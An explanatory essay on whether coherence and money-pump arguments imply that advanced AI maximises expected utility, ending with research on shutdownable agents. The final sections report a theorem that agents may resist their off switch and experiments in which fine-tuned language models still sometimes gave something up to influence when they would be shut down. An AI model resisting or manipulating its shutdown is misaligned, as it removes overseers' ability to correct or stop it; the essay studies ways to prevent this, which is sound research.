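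### Paying a robot to twitch

Their argument starts from the claim that an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy. A superintelligent agent would notice any such failure that humans could notice, and would presumably fix it if that was worth the trouble. It should therefore look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and many people consider such agents dangerous.

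Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, grants that such an agent would look like a maximiser, but denies that this tells us anything about how it will behave. Take any policy, and define a utility for each action a after each history h:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the most anyone can get, so the policy is optimal. A robot that constantly twitches maximises a function that pays 1 for each twitch. Shah's other examples are an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A" and an agent that follows a list of responses generated at random. None of them seems to have a goal, and there is no obvious way to exploit them. (Shah adds that every other policy gets less. This is slightly too strong, because a policy that differs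 only after histories that never occur gets just as much.)

Shah credits the construction to the bottom of page 6 of an earlier paper, which appears to be Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They wanted to show that a suitable reward function exists for any behaviour a user might want. A reward is a number that an AI system receives as it acts and learns to maximise. Let H be the set of histories in which the system behaves as the user intends. If the system gets a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H, then every optimal policy keeps it in H. Leike and colleagues call this example trivial. They were more concerned with whether a system could learn such a reward function from a reasonable amount of data.

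Shah concludes that maximising some utility function does not show that an agent is goal-directed, since the twitching robot also maximises one. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a 2019 reply, accepts this reasoning as "technically sound" but argues that it misses a connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and goals.

Shah argues that even an intelligent robot could just twitch, so the example still applies to an argument about intelligent agents. The robot could predict the future accurately and know how to change it, without this knowledge affecting what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about AI developers, not a consequence of any theorem. Whether training produces agents that care about outcomes is a separate dispute.

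Shah also applies the construction to the fear that an AI system with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a function assigns 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, except that it mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. This function is slightly wrong, but the worst outcome of the error is a stubbed toe. However, the misplaced 1 could just as easily go to a history in which everyone dies, which the agent would then have no reason to avoid. The example still shows that "slightly wrong" means little until we know what kind of function it describes. Shah thinks the fear makes more sense when it concerns slightly wrong goals.

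### When the policy ends the episode

One of the earlier paper's authors pointed out to Shah that his function can fail if an agent's actions affect how long the agent keeps running. Suppose a robot's off switch works only on the second step, and the robot's policy is to twitch on the first step and press the switch on the second. The policy also has to cover the case where the robot has failed to press the switch, and in that case the policy is to twitch.

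A robot that follows this policy gets 2 points and shuts down. A robot that leaves the switch alone misses 1 point on the second step but stays active. If it runs for ten steps and twitches on the other nine, it gets 9 points. Leaving the switch alone therefore scores higher under Shah's function, so the original policy doesn't maximise it.

We can repair the function by giving 1 point only when the current action and all earlier ones match the policy. The robot that ignores the switch then gets 1 point for its first twitch and nothing afterwards, while the robot that shuts down still gets 2. The reward based on H has the same effect if H excludes every history that deviates from the policy at any point.

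Shah replied that he had been assuming an infinite horizon, where nothing the agent does can end the episode, so no agent can gain by lasting longer. After any number of steps, an agent that has followed the policy has one point per step, and an agent that has deviated has at least one point fewer. Both totals grow without limit, but the first stays ahead. It is also larger if later points are discounted to make the totals finite. An episode of fixed length would also solve the problem. The caveat is correct, but it only requires a small change to the function.

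### Inventing an environment as well

McGregor and colleagues prove a similar result about an observer who attributes goals and beliefs to a robot. Shah invents only the utility function, but this observer may also invent the environment the robot supposedly believes it is in. They show that for any deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random, there is an imagined environment and goal for which that policy is uniquely optimal. In the simplest case, the robot can never succeed once it does anything the policy doesn't prescribe, so the twitching robot behaves as if it believed it would fail unless it twitched.

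They also prove the converse, that only deterministic policies can be uniquely optimal in this way. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to twitch left or right is mixing two deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal, both of those policies are too, so the mixture is not uniquely optimal.

The converse can fail if the agent's memory is limited. McGregor and colleagues use the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple version, a driver must pass one motorway exit and take the next, but the exits look identical and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. He fails if he always exits or never exits. If he exits with probability p each time, he succeeds with probability (1 − p)p. This is highest, at 1/4, when p = 1/2, so the best policy for a driver with no memory is a random one.

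McGregor and colleagues describe their result as in a sense a "no-go theorem" for anyone who hopes to identify agents by some special feature of their behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively from either a system's behaviour or its internal states. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework offers no way to choose the most natural of the attributions it permits, but they doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must do exactly what it does. They are more hopeful than Rajcic and Søgaard, and suspect that a better standard will come from the limits on an agent's memory and reasoning.

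### World states and histories

Utilities have more content if they depend only on the current state of the world, not on its history. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) compares the two cases using a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Ngo is examining the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent, and Yudkowsky had used a similar trip as an example of incoherence.

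If utilities are assigned to whole histories, a round trip does not show that the traveller, who may prefer histories that contain one, is incoherent. Ngo concludes that no observed choices can be incoherent on this definition, because some utility function always favours the histories in which the agent made them.

Now suppose that utilities belong to world states, and that a state consists of the traveller's city and how much money he has. He ends up in San Francisco with $150 less than if he had stayed there. If he values money, no utility function on these states makes the final state worth the trip. Enjoying each city while he is in it would not justify the trip either, because he could have stopped at whichever of the three he likes best and saved at least one fare. Circular trading therefore refutes the claim that he maximises a utility function on states, given that he was free to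 stay put and would rather keep his money.

Ngo doubts that this rescues the prediction about advanced AI. No coherence theorem requires an agent's utilities to depend on states, and many reasonable preferences depend on histories. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment doesn't determine whether this has happened, because records may be lost or false. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole piece, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting virtuously also seem to care about more than the resulting state.

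Ngo also points out that the traveller never returns to quite the same state. He is older when he gets back, he may be sunburnt, and he remembers the journey. If we split San Francisco into two states, as we split staying at home for Maurice, the traveller's choices no longer form a circle. To get a prediction, we have to group states by features that we consider important. Ngo thinks it would be better to give up formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. (He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.)

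His point defeats the general prediction, because we cannot know in advance which differences between outcomes an unknown agent will care about. It is a weaker objection to a claim about a particular agent. If we say beforehand that this traveller cares only about which city he is in and how much money he has, a round trip would show that we were wrong.

### Rewards for the current state and action

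AI researchers often describe tasks with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and the action the agent takes in it. Such a reward can make more behaviour optimal than a utility function on states alone can. For example, the circling traveller's behaviour is optimal again if he gets 1 point in each city for boarding the bus that continues his circle. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* notes that every policy that picks an action for each state is optimal for some Markov reward. Even a policy that depends on the whole history is optimal if the reward is always zero, just as any purchase suits a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets.

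Reward functions have limits when a designer wants them to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks of this type, even in environments with only two states, no Markov reward can do so. One example is the task of making a robot on a grid always move in the same direction, where any direction is acceptable.

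Suppose a robot visits two rooms once each and serves the guest in each room an apple or a banana. Its owner wants both guests to get the same fruit, and doesn't mind which. A Markov reward assigns a number to each fruit in each room: a₁ for an apple and b₁ for a banana in the first room, and a₂ and b₂ in the second.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, apple | Yes | a₁ + a₂ |
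| Banana, banana | Yes | b₁ + b₂ |
| Apple, banana | No | a₁ + b₂ |
| Banana, apple | No | b₁ + a₂ |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. No choice of amounts can therefore make both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for the highest total, the unacceptable ones must have that total too. Letting the owner pay more for two apples than for two bananas doesn't help, because the sums still have to match.

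That extra freedom makes other tasks expressible. If the owner objects only to serving two bananas, a reward of 2 for each apple and 1 for each banana gives the acceptable policies totals of 4, 3 and 3, and the unacceptable one 2. But if the three acceptable policies must have equal totals, an apple and a banana must earn the same reward in each room, so serving two bananas gets the same total as the acceptable policies.

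These failures are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting there were some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. The algorithm requires a description of the environment, and a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

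### A fifth axiom

Abel and colleagues begin with policies, whereas Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, begin with an agent's preferences over lotteries whose prizes are finite histories, and ask when a reward can represent them. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history h has a utility u(h), and the reward for a further step t can be the resulting change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but computing them may require a perfect memory of that history.

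A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. In terms of utilities, it says that for any two possible continuations A and B, and any step t that might come before them,

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. Adding the same opening step to both continuations can shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse or enlarge it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward represents them, with γ as the rate at which later rewards lose value.

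The preferences of the robot's owner violate the fifth axiom. Let A be serving an apple in the second room and B be serving a banana there. If the robot has just served an apple, the owner prefers A, so the left side is positive. If it has just served a banana, the owner prefers B, so the left side is negative. But the right side cannot be positive in one case and negative in the other. The preferences of Ngo's musician also violate the axiom if playing the final note is worth nothing to him by itself but a great deal at the end of the piece.

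A reward can express both preferences if we put more into the state. The robot's state could include the fruit it served last, and the musician's could include how much of the piece he has played. Each addition lets the reward represent more preferences, which makes it easier for an agent to count as maximising such a reward. If the state records the whole history, we can use Shah's function.

In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, a robot never enters a second room, so no reward can make one plan for that room better than another. Bowling and colleagues do not count this as a failure of rewards, because their framework allows no preference between plans that lead to the same histories.

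We can also give the agent several rewards at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of Markov rewards picks out that set. For the two guests, one reward could give 1 for an apple in the first room and −1 for an apple in the second, and another could do the reverse. Only the acceptable policies keep both totals at or above zero. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressive power requires violating at least one of their axioms, so an agent with several rewards need not be an expected utility maximiser in their sense.

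### What the agent would do otherwise

To write down Shah's function, we need to know what the policy does after every history, and we can learn nothing more than that from the function. This is consistent with Shah's aim of showing how little it means to say that an agent maximises something. But it doesn't follow that all claims about utility are equally empty, since the square-root function for money could have turned out to be wrong.

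Fitting a utility function to a robot's movements also doesn't show that the robot is coherent. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes this reply to Shah, arguing that coherence arguments concern how an agent's behaviour fits with its internal preferences. If a robot's program ranks being at the door above being anywhere else, but the robot twitches in the corner when it could walk to the door, its behaviour conflicts with its preferences. Shah's function fits the twitching only by ignoring that ranking. Behaviourists cannot use this reply because it relies on preferences that exist apart from behaviour.

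Observers can still look at what the agent would choose in other circumstances. Shah observes that in a deterministic world, where an agent only ever picks one history over another, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require only that its preferences be transitive. When chance is involved, the other axioms also apply, and an agent can violate them even when the outcomes are whole histories. Bowling and colleagues show this for agents that maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit.

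Suppose a self-driving taxi tries to earn as much as it can while using no more than 10 units of energy on average. A slow shift earns 4 and uses 8 units, and a fast shift earns 8 and uses 14. The taxi works slowly, because a fast shift would exceed the limit. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the taxi works or stays in the garage, and it must choose between a slow and a fast shift before the flip. Choosing the fast shift earns 4 and uses 7 units on average, while choosing the slow shift earns 2 and uses 4. The taxi chooses the fast shift, because it earns more and is now within the limit. Independence requires the taxi to make the same choice with and without the coin, so no utilities for a slow shift, a fast shift and a night in the garage can represent its preferences.

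The conflict disappears if a fast shift after a coin toss counts as a different history from a fast shift without one. Knowing what an agent would do in every situation is therefore not enough to refute the claim that it maximises utility, since Shah's function already covers them all. We also have to decide which outcomes count as the same across situations.

In a later exchange with a critic, Shah agreed that it isn't vacuous to say a system maximises expected utility if we know its counterfactual behaviour. He also agreed that the assumptions needed to study a particular system, such as what counts as a limited resource, are often easy and obvious. But he rejects attempts to predict danger from an AI system's intelligence or coherence alone.

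The critic's example was a bacterium swimming in search of food. We might propose that it gathers as much sugar as it can for the energy it uses, and count a unit of sugar as the same outcome wherever in the dish the bacterium finds it. If we then move the sugar to the other side, the bacterium should turn round. If it keeps swimming in the same direction, that is evidence against the proposal, although a function that assigns higher utility to swimming in that direction would fit perfectly.

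## Money pumps and the assumption of complete preferences

The first step in the argument about advanced AI is that an agent which violates the axioms of expected utility theory will follow a dominated strategy. Shah did not dispute this step, but other critics do. It rests mainly on money pumps, the simplest of which exploits a cycle of preferences.

### A penny a trade

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and would pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with a cherry. A trader offers it a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny, then a cherry for the apple and a penny. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with a cherry again, three pence poorer. The trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of pennies.

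Cyclic preferences alone don't guarantee that the trader can take the agent's money. He also has to own the fruit, know what the agent prefers and make his offers in the right order, and the agent's preferences have to stay the same throughout. The agent has to judge each trade by itself, without remembering the earlier ones or foreseeing the later ones. Suppose instead that it knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the trader will leave if it refuses one. It can predict that it would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave it with a cherry and three pence poorer. It would rather keep the banana, so it refuses the second offer, having paid a penny for a fruit it prefers to the one it started with.

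A better-designed sequence of offers exploits even an agent with this foresight. The trader first offers an apple for a penny. If the agent declines, he offers a free banana, and if it declines that too, he offers a free choice between an apple and a cherry. The agent knows it would choose the cherry at the last stage, so it would accept the banana at the stage before. Its first choice is therefore between an apple for a penny and a free banana, and it pays the penny. It could have had the apple for free by declining the first two offers. To do so, it would have to plan to take the free apple and stick to that plan at the last stage, even though it would then prefer the cherry.

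### From money pumps to utility maximisers

In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities of this kind, instead of from axioms. Yudkowsky developed the idea in several essays, including one from 2019. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out an argument inspired by both writers, though he notes that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced. It has two premises:

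- For each of the four axioms, someone can offer an agent that violates it a series of trades leading to a guaranteed loss.
- Advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way, because developers will work hard to make it competent and exploitable agents are less competent.

If both are true, advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximised expected utility.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems AI safety researchers cite for such arguments shows that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. Dominated strategies don't appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey, which derive utilities from axioms. Cox's theorem concerns when degrees of belief behave like probabilities, not preferences.

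Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses. Suppose someone's degrees of belief are 60% that it will rain and 60% that it will stay dry, and they buy tickets accordingly. They pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, so they spend $1.20 to receive $1. But the argument shows only that their degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and it doesn't constrain their preferences.

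The complete class theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument needs. It concerns policies whose results depend on unknown circumstances, such as these, with utilities for each kind of weather:

| Policy | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | 6 | 4 |
| Carry nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Carry a newspaper | 2 | 3 |

The umbrella beats the newspaper in both kinds of weather, so carrying a newspaper is a dominated strategy. Neither of the other policies dominates the other. The umbrella has the highest expected utility if the probability of rain is at least a half, and carrying nothing has the highest if it is at most a half. No probability makes the newspaper best. The theorem generalises this pattern: a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule out none of the possible circumstances. (The agent must be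 able to randomise. A raincoat worth 2 in the rain and 6 in the dry loses to neither the umbrella nor empty hands in both kinds of weather, but tossing a coin between those two gives averages of 3 and 7.)

Thornley points out that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Its proof treats each policy as a point, here with one coordinate for rain and one for dry weather, and uses a line to separate the available points from any that would dominate the chosen one. The slope of the line gives the probabilities. If the agent can't compare getting wet with carrying an umbrella all day, we can't fill in the table with numbers, so the proof has no points to separate.

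Some of Thornley's critics thought he was wrong to conclude that there are no coherence theorems, since the complete class theorem is one for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. That is mostly a disagreement about whether to call the theorem a coherence theorem. The more important question is whether AI agents must have complete preferences.

### Preferential gaps

An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. We can tell which by slightly improving one option. Someone with no preference between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once we add a dollar to it, so they were indifferent. In Thornley's example, an agent has no preference between receiving a Fabergé egg and recovering its lost wedding album. It may still have no preference if we add a dollar to the egg, even though it prefers the egg with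 the dollar to the egg alone. In that case it has a preferential gap, so its preferences are incomplete.

No utility function fits these preferences. If having no preference between two things meant that they had equal utility, the album would have the same utility as both the egg and the egg with a dollar, but those two have different utilities.

The test also gives completeness some empirical content for economists who define preference by choice, although no single choice can violate the axiom. Suppose an agent picks the album over the egg about half the time, and still does so when a dollar is added to the egg, but always picks the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. This pattern is hard to explain by indifference if the agent's tastes don't change and we count the options as the same each time.

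A money pump for completeness uses the same three options. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A⁻ the egg alone and B the album. The agent strictly prefers A to A⁻ but has a gap between B and each of them. It can take A now or move on to a second choice, between A⁻ and B. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may move on. It doesn't prefer B to A⁻, so it may then take A⁻. It ends up with the egg alone when it could have had the egg and a dollar. This can happen even if the agent knew from the start what the choices would be.

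Thornley replies that the agent's preferences allowed it to choose otherwise at both steps. He suggests that it follow a policy of never choosing an option if it has already turned down one it strictly prefers. After refusing A, it would then have to take B rather than A⁻. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred A⁻ to B.

The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent wouldn't refuse an option A if everything it could later get were worse than A, so it always has some permissible option left. The policy also never makes it take a permissible option B over a forbidden option C that it prefers. C is forbidden because it is worse than some option A that the agent refused earlier. If B were worse than C, then by transitivity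 B would also be worse than A, and the policy would forbid B too.

One critic observed that Thornley's defence replaces an assumption about preferences with several about foresight, knowledge of the trades and adherence to a particular policy, and Thornley agreed. The policy also requires the agent to remember what it has refused, so its choices depend on its history as well as on the available options. But someone making a coherence argument about superintelligent AI can hardly object to the assumption that the agent remembers and plans.

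### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that he could use money pumps to supply the missing premises. The penny trades exploit an agent with cyclic preferences. If an agent cannot compare two goods, Yudkowsky would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a cycle, and the agent shouldn't object because it has no preference between them. Adding these pumps to the complete class theorem would, in his view, give a coherence theorem.

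In the egg example, Yudkowsky would first offer the agent B in exchange for A, and then A⁻ in exchange for B. An agent that follows Thornley's policy accepts the first swap but refuses the second, because it has already given up A, which is better than A⁻. The agent can therefore lack a preference between two goods and still sometimes refuse to exchange one for the other.

Thornley also objected that the penny trades rule out only cycles, which is weaker than requiring transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C violates transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Another participant in the discussion proposed a money pump for such an agent. The agent starts with C, pays a dollar for B, then pays another dollar for A. If it is indifferent between A and C, it will then trade A for C plus a dollar, ending with C and a dollar less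 than it started with. Thornley accepted that this pump works for indifference, but an agent with a preferential gap between A and C may refuse the last trade even for the extra dollar.

The participant then changed the example so that the agent chooses between A and C at the start. If it picked C, it could pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, which it could have had for nothing. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would see that choosing C leads to A minus two pence, and so would choose A.

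Yudkowsky wanted a concrete example of something that steers the future powerfully, doesn't follow dominated strategies and can't be viewed as maximising expected utility. Without one, he said, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which can't be exploited because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock isn't an example of incompleteness, since we can represent it as indifferent between everything. Someone else proposed an agent that prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if it has at least as much of both fruits and more of one. It would work to get more fruit, but no utility function would describe how it compares a basket with more apples to one with more bananas. The example shows that such preferences can direct behaviour, though it isn't evidence that training would produce them.

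### John, David and the pizza

Another argument against preferential gaps is that an agent would do better without them, even if a trader cannot force a loss on an agent that has them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine John and David, who share a pizza and will change its topping only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

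| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then receive one offer, which is equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. They swap only if they have mushroom and the offer is pepperoni. So they finish with anchovy half the time, mushroom a quarter of the time and pepperoni a quarter of the time.

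Now suppose they sign a contract beforehand. John agrees not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They still have anchovy half the time, but now they have pepperoni the other half and never mushroom. Each gains 0.25 in expected utility. If the offer were three times as likely to be pepperoni as anchovy, David would lose too many anchovy pizzas under this contract. They could fix this by making his half apply with probability one third.

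The contract gives the pair a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any system that prefers one option to another, but doesn't rank a third against either, has a similar incentive to complete its preferences. They conclude that an agent that avoids dominated strategies will be a utility maximiser. They acknowledge problems with the argument. John and David are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract, and two people who expect different offers may not find a contract they both like.

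The loss in the example comes from John and David's rule for trading as much as from the gaps in their preferences. If they accepted every swap except one for a topping they both liked less, they would get the same results as under the contract without ranking anchovy against anything. That rule alone would be dangerous, because someone could move them from pepperoni to anchovy and then from anchovy to mushroom, but Thornley's policy would stop them from making the second swap. So Wentworth and Lorell have shown that a system with gaps does badly if it keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative, but they haven't shown that it has to behave this way.

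*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) supports this answer with a formal version of Thornley's policy. The agent picks any plan that is acceptable to it now and that no other such plan strictly dominated at an earlier point. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proofs cover agents that reason backwards from later choices. They also cover agents that pursue whichever plan looks best at the time, under a restriction on how probabilities may depend on plans.

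These results assume neither completeness nor transitivity. They require only that no chain of options, each at least as good as the next, leads back to its start if any step is a strict preference. This condition rules out the agent that Thornley agreed could lose a dollar, which prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. It allows an agent with those two strict preferences to have a preferential gap between A and C.

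The policy might still gradually close the gaps. Once an agent has refused the egg plus a dollar, it will reliably choose the album over the egg, as if it preferred the album. After enough such choices, it might behave like a utility maximiser in every respect. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. Some gaps may close in practice if the agent encounters options it had never considered, but Petersen proves a limit on how many, and this limit depends on the number of options the agent cannot compare.

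This argument shows that a capable agent can keep gaps in its preferences, but not that it is likely to have any. A critic of Petersen's proposal argued that anyone who can build an agent with incomplete preferences and a rule for managing them can just as easily build one with complete preferences, which needs no such rule. Thornley has conceded that training might well produce something close to an expected utility maximiser. He mainly denies that money pumps would turn an agent into one after its developers had given it other preferences.

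### The other axioms

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the most careful case for the axioms. But Gustafsson argues that rational agents should satisfy them, not that AI systems will. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also all assume completeness, so if his money-pump argument for completeness fails, the other three don't apply to agents with preferential gaps.

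Bales is more sympathetic to the money pump for completeness than Thornley is, and suspects that it works if we only want to model how an AI system behaves. He thinks the coherence argument fails at continuity instead, because nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates only this axiom. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, however small. The agent does get something for its penny, though the trade may look foolish. An AI system that assigned infinite disvalue to some outcome could behave this way without being incompetent. Bales suggests that we could drop continuity, though the model may then predict less, or adopt it as a simplifying assumption.

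### What coherence costs

Bales also doubts that developers, or competition between AI systems, would remove every exploitable preference. A preference cycle does no harm unless it leads to bad trades, and someone can exploit it deliberately only if they know about it and own the goods in question. People usually take advantage of others by lying to them, threatening them or knowing more about the market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against any of these. Developers who wanted an AI system to avoid losing money might do better to teach it about finance.

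Company boards illustrate how exploitable preferences can survive competition. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. By majority vote, their board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many boards vote by majority anyway, presumably because such cycles rarely hurt them or because voting has other advantages. The analogy with AI systems is loose because a board could notice a trader exploiting the cycle and change its procedure, though an AI system could do the same.

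Coherence also takes computation. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world is intractable, and an agent that always behaved as if it had calculated them would have to solve the same problem some other way. An agent can use a coarser description or approximate the calculation, but it then loses detail or accuracy.

An AI system with cyclic preferences also faces a problem if it trains its own successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and gives the successor a transitive ranking with A above C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C to A. So removing the cycle isn't a clear improvement by the original system's own preferences.

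Bales concludes that exploitability probably pushes AI systems towards behaving more like expected utility maximisers, especially in situations they often face or where someone is likely to exploit them. This conjecture is reasonable, but much weaker than the claim that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms. The conjecture also gives little reason to expect complete preferences if agents with preferential gaps can avoid the same losses by following Thornley's policy.

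### Dominated acts in Savage's theory

An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms may still be indifferent to a sure improvement. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (Li 2026) presents a proof by Li and Jingni Yang that these axioms conflict with the principle that one act is better than another if it is never worse and is strictly better throughout some event with positive probability.

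The reason is easiest to see in a lottery that draws one of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, each equally likely. Each number must have a probability of zero, because any positive probability would add up to more than 1 over enough numbers. Savage's theory allows this because it requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many events. Suppose one act pays $1 whatever the number, and another pays $1 plus 1/n dollars if the number is n. The second always pays more. But the first million numbers together have a probability of zero, and beyond them the extra payment is less than a millionth of a dollar. The same reasoning works for any larger cutoff, so if utility is proportional to money in this range, the expected gain is smaller than any positive amount and must be zero. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two acts.

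*Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker 1993) had already described an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms and is willing to exchange an act for one that is certain to turn out worse. Li adds that the problem arises for every probability function Savage's theory permits, provided the outcomes include a continuous range, such as amounts of money. When there are uncountably many states, the proof needs the axiom of constructibility, an extra assumption from set theory.

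The mathematics is more secure than what Li infers from it about AI. The conflict disappears for acts with finitely many outcomes, as Wakker showed, and a digital system can distinguish only finitely many outcomes. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) lists other ways to block the construction, such as requiring probabilities to add up over infinitely many events or adding dominance as an axiom. Li accepts such repairs but says they give up Savage's aim of covering every conceivable act.

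Li's result is compatible with Yudkowsky and Omohundro's argument that agents which violate the axioms risk dominated strategies. It shows that agents which satisfy Savage's axioms can still be indifferent between a dominated act and one that always pays more. Since the agent is only indifferent, it could adopt a rule of breaking ties in favour of the act that pays more. An advocate of coherence who accepts this rule can't easily object when Thornley gives his agent a rule for choosing between options it cannot rank.

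### Training agents to have preferential gaps

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from the problem of designing AI agents that let people shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a theorem of Thornley's that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to stop anyone pressing its off switch if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and will press the switch itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. An agent with complete preferences avoids both only if it is exactly indifferent between the two prospects, and a small improvement to either would end that indifference. Incomplete preferences allow a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that would survive such an improvement.

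*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent would try to do well however long it runs, but would have no preference between running for a short time and a long time.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a reward meant to produce this behaviour. The reward shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same game length. They tested it in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares and collects coins. Some squares contain a button that makes the game longer. They scored agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split about 0.47. Usefulness is the number of coins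 the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

The first experiments used small agents that learn a separate entry for each situation. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments to neural networks, which they trained with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested on gridworlds the agents had not seen. Their paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports that the agents trained with PPO scored 11% higher on Usefulness than baseline agents, and those trained with A2C scored 18% higher.

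The researchers also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them in an unfamiliar setting where they could give something up to influence when they would be shut down. An agent with the intended preferences should never do this, because it would be worse off whenever the shutdown happens.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
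| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

So the training changed the models' behaviour a good deal on tasks they had not practised, but they still fairly often gave something up to influence shutdown. Both models are also small by current standards.

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform badly when a longer life would be useful. Suppose a short game contains one coin and a long game contains 100. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects 100, while a neutral agent extends it with probability one half and collects 50.5 on average. Both get the maximum score for Usefulness, because that measure compares an agent only with the best result for the length it chose. As Thorstad notes, Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from usefulness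 in the ordinary sense.

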